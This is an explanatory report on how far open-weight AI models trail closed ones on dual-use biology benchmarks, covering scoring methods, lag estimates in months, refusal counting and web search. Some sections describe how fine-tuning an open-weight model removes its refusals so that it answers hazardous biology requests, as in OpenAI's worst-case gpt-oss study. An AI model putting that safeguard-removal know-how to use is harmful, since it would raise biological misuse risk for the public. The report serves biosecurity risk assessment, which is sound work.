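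Differences in grading may explain part of this 20-point gap. Reflection had a jury of three open-weight models decide by majority whether each written answer was correct. If its jury was stricter than SecureBio's grader, the gap would look larger than it is. But to explain the whole gap, the jury would have to reject about three in ten of the answers that SecureBio's grader accepts. That seems unlikely because both use the experts' lists of what a correct answer must contain.

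The closed models' scores also vary. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol puts that model about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of roughly 59% for GPT-5.5 instead of the 53.2% from April. The April figure was for a pre-release version, and OpenAI may have improved the model before launch. The test is also small. Its 96 questions belong to 46 scenarios, so a model that misunderstands one scenario can get several questions wrong. These uncertainties are not large enough to eliminate a 20-point gap, but the true gap could be well above or below 20 points.

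One possible reason for the larger gap is that rare facts appear in few documents, and bigger models generally retain more of these facts. Closed models may be bigger or trained on more specialist data, but their developers publish too little about either for outsiders to check.

### Models missing from the comparison

Reflection's comparison leaves out Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 46.5, while Beam scores about 17.7. Kimi K3.1 Pro may not be as far ahead in biology, since Beam came first on the Human Pathogen test and beat Kimi K3 on VCT-v2 despite its low index score. On World Class Bio, however, Beam was 10 points behind Kimi K3. General ability seems to matter more for some biology tests than for others.

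Kimi K3.1 Pro does appear on the *BioMysteryBench leaderboard*, where Vals AI ranks open-weight and closed models together. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 81.1%. Kimi K3.1 Pro is seventh with 75.6%, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 74.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 71.1%, and three points ahead of Kimi K3. The 5.5-point gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the gap on virology. Models work on each problem for many minutes, so the scores reflect persistence and skill with software as well as knowledge of biology.

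### Scores by test and year

The table gives the highest open-weight and closed scores in these sources, in per cent, and the difference between them where both exist. An empty cell means no source gives a usable figure. The years are when the open-weight models came out.

| Test | Year | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | Human experts | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 2023 | 76.3 (Yi-34B) | 81.6 (GPT-4) | 60 | 5.3 |
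| WMDP-Bio | 2025 | 86.4 (Llama 4 Maverick) | about 87 (o1) | 60 | under 1 |
| VCT | 2024 | | 35 (o1) | 22.1 | |
| VCT | 2025 | 40.7 (gpt-oss-120b, text only) | 48 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 22.1 | about 7 |
| VCT-v2 | 2026 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2, text only) | about 61 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 21.1 (text only) | about 5 |
| Human Pathogen test | 2025 | 48.1 (gpt-oss-120b) | | 31 | |
| Human Pathogen test | 2026 | 61 (Beam) | 64.7 (GPT-5.5) | 31 | about 4 |
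| Molecular Biology test | 2025 | 47.4 (gpt-oss-120b) | | 33 | |
| Molecular Biology test | 2026 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | about 60 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 33 | about 1 |
| World Class Bio | 2026 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | 68 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 14 | about 20 |
| BioLP-Bench | 2025 | 25.0 (gpt-oss-120b) | | | |
| BioMysteryBench | 2026 | 75.6 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 81.1 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | | 5.5 |

The 2025 closed-model score for WMDP-Bio is slightly old because it comes from o1, which dates from December 2024. For the Human Pathogen test, the table leaves out Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4. Both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%.

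The table may understate the gaps on SecureBio's three newer tests. SecureBio's summary of its GPT-6.2 Astra results gives only the direction of change on these tests, so the closed scores in the table come from models released earlier in 2026, and the current best may be higher. The best open-weight scores may also be higher than the table shows, because it doesn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Saturation and real improvement

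The gap on WMDP-Bio closed partly because open-weight models improved. The best open-weight score rose by 10 points from Yi-34B to Llama 4 Maverick. Small models also improved. O'Brien and colleagues measured 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, while Li and colleagues had measured 65.5% for Zephyr-7B, a model of about the same size.

Closed models gained only about five points on WMDP-Bio between GPT-4 and o1 because the benchmark had too few hard questions left to measure most of their progress in biology. On the VCT, the best closed score in TakeOverBench's list rose from 19% to 35% between May and December 2024 alone. Open-weight models could therefore match closed models on WMDP-Bio while they were still well behind on the VCT.

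*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found the same problem across biology tests. It used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. A question that every model gets right cannot help to rank them. Many of the tasks were uninformative in this way, and models' recent gains were mostly on the difficult ones.

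Questions that don't distinguish between models also shrink the score gap. If all leading models answer half of a test's questions correctly, and closed models are 10 points ahead on the other half, the gap on the whole test is 5 points. A small gap on an old test may therefore reflect a larger gap on the questions that still distinguish between models.

On the VCT, by contrast, open-weight models have improved. Their best score rose from about 27% in April 2025 to 41% in August and 56% in late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61%, so higher scores were possible throughout. The last increase is less certain because the test version changed, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on both versions, so VCT-v2 is probably not much easier.

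Most of the narrowing on the VCT seems to have happened in 2025, and much of it was due to one model, gpt-oss-120b. Before its release the gap was about 16 points. Since then open-weight and closed models have improved at a similar rate, and the gap has stayed between three and seven points. Tests of this size can't show a trend within that range. The larger change since 2025 is in the number of developers with high-scoring models. In Meta's comparison only OpenAI's model was clearly above the expert average on the VCT, while in Reflection's, models from at least five developers scored above 50% on VCT-v2.

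The reason for the small gap on the Molecular Biology test is less clear. The best open-weight score rose by 12 points from gpt-oss-120b to Kimi K3, and most of that rise must be real improvement. But the leading open and closed models now score close to 60%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than its predecessor. Scores on the Human Pathogen test cluster similarly, with five open-weight models at 60% or 61% and GPT-5.5 not far above them.

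All-or-nothing marking can put a test's practical maximum well below 100%, so a test may be close to saturation even when models score only 60%. Suppose that each question has seven statements and that 5% of the statements on the test have the wrong official answer. A model that judged every statement correctly would match all seven official answers on only about 70% of questions (0.95⁷). With errors in 3% of the statements, the maximum would be about 81%. Nobody has shown that SecureBio's tests contain this many errors, and VCT scores are still rising, which suggests that the VCT, at least, has not reached its limit. If scores on the other two tests stay near 60% while models keep improving elsewhere, saturation will become the more likely explanation for the small gaps between open and closed models on those tests.

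### Open-weight models and the expert baseline

Open-weight models now clearly outscore experts on the text-only part of the VCT. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, and at least five other open-weight models scored above 50%, compared with 21.1% for experts on the same part of VCT-v2. Unlike the experts, the models had no internet access.

In 2025, gpt-oss-120b became the first open-weight model to clearly outscore experts, with 40.7% against their 22%. The other three models in Meta's comparison scored between 23.8% and 27.3%, so close to the experts' score that the difference could be due to chance. Closed models had clearly outscored the experts by December 2024, when o1 scored 35%.

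Open-weight models also score well above experts on SecureBio's other tests. All 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* beat the expert score on both the Human Pathogen test and the Molecular Biology test. On World Class Bio, where open-weight models are far behind closed ones, Kimi K3 scored more than three times the experts' 14%.

Neither Meta nor Reflection gives an open-weight score for the full VCT. Both left out the questions with images, which make up more than 60% of each version. Virologists often diagnose a problem by looking at their cells under a microscope, so these questions cover a large part of the skill the VCT is meant to measure. An open-weight model could do very well on the written questions and still be poor at interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment.

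## How many months open models trail, and how the lag is calculated

Estimates published since October 2025 put open-weight models between three and ten months behind closed ones. Almost all of them measure general ability or skill at hacking. In a post about safeguards for biology, SecureBio said that closed models lead by around four months, but it gave no data or source for the figure. The lag in biology therefore has to be estimated from the general figures and checked against the few biology scores with dates.

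### Timing one score on one test

The simplest method is to measure the lag separately for each test and score. For example, OpenAI's closed model o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, set record scores on several tests. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 matched some of those scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months at those scores.

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used this method to estimate lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. Those figures describe models from 2023 and 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest.

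A larger analysis from the first half of 2026 used 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight fully or partly private. On most of them, it measured the lag separately at every five-percentage-point step in score, which gave about 110 measurements in all. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. None of the 17 is a biology test, although a few, such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU, include biology questions.

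This method works well only if the testers ran all the important models. If the first open-weight model to reach a score wasn't tested, a later one is counted instead and the lag looks too long. If a closed model is missing, the lag can look too short. The analysts excluded measurements where they thought a missing model would have made a large difference. They left most of these decisions to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and overruled it only to restore measurements.

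Luck also affects the measured lag, because the first model to pass a given score has often done slightly better than it would on a second attempt. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to pass a score early by luck, which makes the lag look longer.

A lag of eight months, measured this way, means that the best open-weight model today is about as good as the best closed model was eight months ago. Open-weight models may take more or less time than that to match today's closed models, and nobody can measure the actual time until the open-weight models catch up.

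### Combining many tests into one ability score

CAISI instead combines results from many tests into a single ability score for each model. Its method is a simple form of item response theory, the statistical technique that RAND applied to biology tests. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

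Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

Under the formula, a model's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of d points multiplies them by 10^(d/400).

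CAISI calculates the lag by comparing a model's ability with the abilities of earlier models. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model scored 800, with a margin of error of 28. That was similar to GPT-5's score. OpenAI had released GPT-5 about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

The same method put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, about six months behind. A change of tests may explain part of the improvement from eight months to six. The DeepSeek evaluation gave abstract reasoning a fifth of the weight, and DeepSeek did badly on it, while CAISI's July results for GLM-5.2 cover only cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics.

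Strictly speaking, CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, but at the frontier this is close to comparing open-weight with closed models.

### A worked example: DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 in the DeepSeek evaluation, 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Since 10^(460/400) is about 14, GPT-5.5 should have about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any task. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

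The gap looks much smaller on individual benchmarks. This table shows the two models' scores on some of them and the ratio between the odds that those scores imply:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
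| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |

A benchmark's average score hides much of the difference between two models when many of its questions are very easy or very hard. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that DeepSeek was 14 times worse overall but only 1.3 to 2.7 times worse at science.

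Suppose a test has 100 questions. DeepSeek has a 99% chance of solving 70 of them, a 50% chance of solving 10, and almost no chance (0.1%) of solving the other 20. It would score about 74%. A model with 14 times the odds on every question would score about 80%, because its chance of success would be much higher only on the 10 questions that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving. The actual scores on FrontierScience were 74% and 79%, which are compatible with a 14-fold advantage in odds.

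The ratios are also imprecise near the top of the scale. CAISI's July report gives the GPQA scores to one decimal place (95.5% and 90.4%), which lowers the ratio from 2.7 to about 2.3. On FrontierScience, each score has a standard error of about three points, so the gap between the two models could be close to zero or more than ten points.

Comparing DeepSeek with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gives better evidence that the lag depends on the subject. Overall, Opus 4.6 was about 200 points ahead, or roughly three times the odds. It led by 14 points or more on cybersecurity, abstract reasoning and CAISI's private software test. But DeepSeek was two points ahead on FrontierScience and one point behind on GPQA Diamond. Opus 4.6 was about two months old at the time, so DeepSeek may have been only a few months behind in science. The lag would be longer if an earlier closed model had already reached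 the same scores, and DeepSeek may have benefited because both science tests are public.

Neither test is specifically about biology. GPQA Diamond also covers chemistry and physics. CAISI says in its July report that it used only the science olympiad problems from FrontierScience. It gave the natural sciences a fifth of the weight in DeepSeek's overall score, so biology counted for less than a fifth. An open-weight model could therefore be much better or worse at biology than its overall score suggests, and the overall lag would hardly change.

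### Epoch AI's index and its rule for catching up

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works like CAISI's scale, but Epoch AI fits a similar curve to models' scores on whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. The curve lets some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index. A point on the ECI is not the same size as a point on CAISI's scale.

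In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It compared the dates when open-weight and closed models reached each level of the index, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4, though it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

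In May 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of about four months between January and May of that year. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted the time from that date to the day being measured as the day's lag, then averaged the daily lags.

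The rule for "not significantly better" is lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. So an open-weight model could count as having caught up with a closed model that was probably better. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

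The six-month figure is probably the better guide to how long open-weight models take to catch up. The average gap in Epoch AI's 2026 data was 8 points. The best closed models have improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a separate Epoch AI estimate, and at that rate gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

The choice of starting date can also change a lag by months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, slightly above GPT-5. The lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025. But GPT-5 and models of about the same level remained the best available until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The lag is five months if counted from that date, when closed models first moved ahead of Kimi K2.6.

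Epoch AI's 2026 method calculates the lag in the second way, while CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5 uses the first, which probably explains part of the difference between their estimates.

### The general estimates side by side

AISI gave a range of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but took it from external data, so it is not an independent measurement. Here are the main estimates of general ability:

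| Estimate | Date | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | November 2024 | Scores on single tests | 5 to 22 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| AISI | Late 2025 | External data | 4 to 8 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 |
| 17-benchmark analysis | First half of 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| 17-benchmark analysis | First half of 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
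| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, lenient rule | 4 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, strict rule | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four subjects | About 6 |

In *On Kimi K3* (July 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He did not calculate the figure, but it falls in the middle of the 2026 estimates.

Cybersecurity is the only area related to misuse where several groups have measured the lag. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) did not give a lag in months. It found that Kimi K3 did better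 than GLM-5.2 but completed on average only 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, so they cannot replace a measurement in biology. However, they show that the lag can vary within one subject. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks that test a single skill and almost seven months behind on the long simulated attack. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

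### How the lag has changed since 2023

The lag has gone up and down since 2023. In Epoch AI's data, an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, first matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for a few weeks there was no measurable lag.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their release put closed models ahead again until DeepSeek's R1 caught up with o1-preview in January 2025. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was smallest around then and has since grown on both public and private tests.

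Epoch AI's averages also rose, from three months to four, but this is weak evidence of a trend. The first average covers almost three years, including the period in 2024 when open-weight models had caught up, while the second covers only five months. Epoch AI calculated the two averages differently, and four months is well within the margin of error of the first. In cybersecurity, AISI found the lag was shrinking over roughly the same period.

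Closed models are also improving faster than they used to, so the same lag now means a bigger gap in ability. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, which he thinks is fewer months behind than earlier open-weight models were. According to Epoch AI, the best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year on its index, less than half the rate since reasoning models appeared. At these rates, a six-month lag is now a gap of about 7 points, up from about 3.

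### What makes the lag look shorter or longer

AI companies do not always release their best models, and public estimates leave out models without enough published scores. Closed developers may therefore be further ahead than the estimates suggest. This matters more for judging what AI companies can do than for comparing the models the public can use.

Open-weight models do worse relative to closed models on private tests than on public ones. Epoch AI thinks this may be because their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. Test questions in the training data (contamination) would have the same effect. If either is happening, public tests understate the lag, and the 17-benchmark analysis suggests they could understate it by almost half.

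Part of the difference could have other causes. To protect private questions, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faults in a host's setup can lower the scores. Some private tests have also been less private for closed models. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and testing a closed model on the ARC-AGI tests requires sending the questions to its developer's servers. Both could raise closed models' scores and make the lag look too long.

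SecureBio's newer biology tests are private, like the tests on which the 17-benchmark analysis found the longer lag.

Once a test is saturated, closed models can no longer set new records for open-weight models to match. The lag at the top score still shows how long open-weight models took to reach that score, but not how far ahead closed models are now. WMDP-Bio is saturated, so it can't provide a current lag for the leading models.

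A developer can make its model look better by reporting the tests on which it does well. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro looked about as good as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look worse.

The same thing happened with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored significantly lower than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. Both results are reasons to prefer outside testers' figures, but they don't help decide how much weight biology should have.

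### Where SecureBio's four months comes from

The estimate that open models trail closed ones by four months appears in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a mid-2026 post. SecureBio uses it to argue that strong safeguards on closed models offer little protection if open-weight models with weaker safeguards are only slightly less capable. SecureBio refers to "capabilities" in general and doesn't say whether it means biological capabilities.

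The BioTIER benchmark measures whether models refuse to answer, not how much they know (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), so the number of months open models trail cannot come from its own results.

SecureBio's figure most likely comes from Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, which gives the same number and which people working on biosecurity were already discussing. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reported the estimate to readers interested in AI and biology, and noted that Epoch AI's definition of catching up was generous. If so, SecureBio's figure is a general estimate made with a lenient rule, and the corresponding strict figure is six months.

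SecureBio may instead have used its own data. Its Bio Capabilities Index uses the same method as Epoch AI's index, so SecureBio could also calculate a lag from it. That would be the most direct measurement available, since SecureBio tests open-weight and closed models with the same settings. But the post does not connect the four-month figure to the index, and SecureBio's announcement of the index gives no lag. Until SecureBio explains the figure, it should not count as separate evidence about biology.

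### A rough lag for biology

It is possible to make a rough check by applying the single-test method to the biology scores that have dates. For each test, this table shows an early open-weight model with a high score, and a closed model that had already reached about the same score:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | o3, April 2025 | About 4 |
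| Molecular Biology test | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | About 1 |
| Human Pathogen test | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | At least 3 |
| World Class Bio | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | At least 7 |

The last two lags are minimums, and the first two could also be too short, because an earlier closed model may have reached the same score. The table again leaves out Claude Opus 4 because it refused so many questions.

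The VCT figure also compares a text-only score with a score on the whole test. If OpenAI's earlier o1 did better on text than on images, it may have reached gpt-oss-120b's score in December 2024, in which case the lag would be almost eight months.

The more recent VCT results are even harder to compare because the models answered different sets of questions. GLM-5.2 scored 56% on the text questions of VCT-v2, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54% on the full VCT in June 2026, the month GLM-5.2 came out. These scores therefore don't establish that open-weight models had caught up by then. The lag could be longer on questions with images. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

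World Class Bio gives the clearest evidence of a long lag. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63% on the questions it answered and refused about 16% of the test. Counting every refusal as wrong lowers its score to about 53%, still above the 48% that Kimi K3 scored more than seven months later. If Kimi K3 was graded more strictly, that could explain the five-point gap, but probably not the 15-point gap between the scores on answered questions.

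The one-month lag in molecular biology is much less convincing. That test may be near saturation, and a difference of a few questions could change which closed model counts as the first to reach Kimi K3's score.

A reasonable estimate is that open models trail closed ones by three to eight months in biology as a whole in late 2026. Most of the general estimates fall within this range, as do the VCT and Human Pathogen results. The lag may be shorter for routine laboratory methods and is probably at least seven months for rare specialist knowledge. Confidence in the range is low because it depends on four tests, a handful of models and scores from different testers. The evidence makes a lag of more than a year unlikely for the kind of knowledge the VCT tests, but it is too weak to show whether the lag in biology is longer or shorter than the lag in general ability.

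## How refusals, extra training and web search change the measured gap

The estimate of three to eight months is based on test scores, which depend partly on how testers count refusals, whether they test a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and whether they let the model search the web. How they count refusals can by itself turn a lead for closed models into a tie.

### Counting refusals

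Suppose an open-weight model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. A closed model refuses 40 of the questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right. If refusals count as wrong answers, the closed model scores 45% and trails by 15 points. If the tester leaves out refusals, it scores 45 out of 60, or 75%, and leads by 15 points. The 75% is the closed model's refusal-corrected score, which is its accuracy on the questions it answered.

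If the closed model had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the 40 refused questions it got right, so neither figure can be taken as its full score. The width of that range always equals the refusal rate. A 5% refusal rate therefore has little effect on a comparison, but a 40% rate can make it useless.

Real refusal rates can be even higher. In SecureBio's results for the Human Pathogen test, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the 100 questions, so its score is based on at most about ten questions' worth of answers. GPT-5.4 refused 35%, so its score if it had answered every question could fall anywhere in a 35-point range. By comparison, GPT-5.5 and the best open-weight model are only about four points apart.

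Leaving refusals out can make a model's score too high, because models are more likely to refuse questions that look dangerous. If those questions are also the most specialised ones, the remaining questions are easier than the whole test. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refuse conceptual questions more often than other developers' models, which mostly refuse practical ones. Two refusal-corrected scores on the same test can therefore come from different sets of questions. Opus 4 refused more than half of the Molecular Biology test, even though that test covers routine laboratory methods.

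A fairer correction would compare models only on the questions they all answered, but including Opus 4 would leave very few questions from the Human Pathogen test.

On World Class Bio, the closed models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 lead Kimi K3 by eight to nine points, but they are about level with it when their refusals are counted as wrong. Counting refusals this way lowers GPT-5.2's score from 56% to about 47% and GPT-5.4's from 57% to about 48%. Kimi K3 scored 47.9% with its own refusals, if any, counted as wrong.

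The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam's World Class Bio score as 37.9% with refusals counted as wrong and 39.8% with them excluded. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions, and excluding these moved it from eighth to sixth place among the 13 open-weight models. On SecureBio's other three tests, Reflection did not record refusals separately, so they counted as wrong answers. This may make some open-weight scores slightly too low and the gap to closed models slightly too wide. The effect on the top scores is limited. Beam, for example, got 61% of the Human Pathogen test right, so it cannot have refused more than 39% of it.

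It can also be hard to decide what counts as a refusal. In longer tasks that involved software tools, SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 decline a request and then give a partly or even fully correct answer. SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores for its protein-design tasks leave out every attempt that contained a refusal, including those that earned marks, so they don't count some of the help the model gave.

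### Versions that developers lend to testers

Developers can reduce the problem by giving testers a version of a closed model with fewer safeguards. Often they switch off only the filters around the model, so it can still refuse questions as it was trained to. SecureBio had access to a version of GPT-5.5 like this for a week in April 2026. The model refused no questions on the VCT or the Molecular Biology test, 0.1% of those on the Human Pathogen test and 4.9% of those on World Class Bio.

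GPT-5.4's refusal rate on the Human Pathogen test was 35%, while GPT-5.5's was almost zero, but GPT-5.4 wasn't necessarily the more cautious model. SecureBio warns that the refusal figure for GPT-5.4 on another test includes blocks by OpenAI's filters, which were off for GPT-5.5. If the same is true of the Human Pathogen test, much of the difference came from the filters.

A developer can also produce a "helpful-only" version of a model, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 to estimate the most help someone could get from o3 by bypassing its safeguards.

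The fairest way to compare what models know is to test a helpful-only closed model against an open-weight model that someone has trained not to refuse. OpenAI made this comparison in 2025. The public never has access to helpful-only versions of closed models, so their scores are a poor guide to what the public can get from a closed model.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b further so that it would stop refusing requests and do as well as possible on biology tests with web search. OpenAI assumed an attacker with specialist staff and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

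OpenAI compared the result with the helpful-only o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It ran four tests of its own: a test of tacit knowledge, a version of ProtocolQA with written answers, a test requiring long written answers about biological threats, and TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols that experts had worked with themselves and that are not available online. SecureBio's four tests provided an outside check, but they included only one open-weight model from another developer, DeepSeek's.

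| Test | Further-trained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 1 point ahead | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Behind | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Behind | Clearly ahead |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search |

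Refusals can hide how much a model knows. On the long-answer test, the public version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. After the extra training, the model scored above OpenAI's approximate expert baseline of 20%.

On the other tests the public version seldom refused, so refusals hid less of its ability. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web search. Even after training specifically to find mistakes in protocols, gpt-oss scored below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA. Asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common answer did not help either. This suggests that an attacker can quickly recover what an open-weight model already knows but will find it much harder to add new ability.

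The study also tested whether gpt-oss was much weaker in biology because OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train it. OpenAI had not done this for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the smaller datasets seem to have made little difference.

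Removing material from the training data may work better. The small models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted later attempts to train the knowledge back in. Wallace and colleagues did not try to restore the material that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that doing so might have raised its scores further.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the weights. OpenAI also warned that a series of such small steps could eventually bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

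The study gives only a rough measure of the gap. OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what they could do. Some margins of error were several points wide, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI also wanted to release the model it was assessing.

A model that matched o3 in August 2025 could still have been some way behind the best closed model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its label for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, but it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released that July, as High.

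### The effect of web search

Search can make up for missing knowledge, so it may help the weaker model more. OpenAI's results are consistent with some such effect, but they don't show that search closes the gap. Even with search, DeepSeek R1-0528 scored a few points below the further-trained gpt-oss on SecureBio's tests. Closed models can also search, and a stronger model may choose better searches and evaluate the results more accurately.

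The effect of search should also vary by test. ProtocolQA is based on published protocols, and OpenAI had to block certain websites so that models with search could not look up the correct version. Search should help less on the VCT because SecureBio removed questions that people could answer by searching. On World Class Bio, search might supply some of the rare facts that open-weight models lack, but not the unpublished ones. Kimi K3 had no search tool when Reflection tested it, so a person using it with a search engine might score higher than the model did alone.

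### Newer open-weight models

In 2026, Thinking Machines repeated part of OpenAI's exercise. The company describes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* how it trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its dual-use tests. External testers also examined the models and found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose.

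That conclusion compares Inkling with other open-weight models, so it is weak evidence about the gap to closed ones. There is less evidence about the strongest Chinese models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals in place, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI was about hacking. Reflection ran all the models in its comparison with their recommended settings. These models refuse less than gpt-oss did, so their refusals probably hide less knowledge. Extra training and a search tool could still raise their published scores, so those scores should be read as a minimum.

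### What ordinary users receive

SecureBio's BioTIER tests models as their developers release them, which is how most people use them. Experts wrote its 542 prompts, of which 398 are hazardous enough that SecureBio thinks models should refuse to answer them for the general public. The other 144 are harmless, although many deal with sensitive subjects. Other AI models judge whether each response contains the substance of what the prompt asked for.

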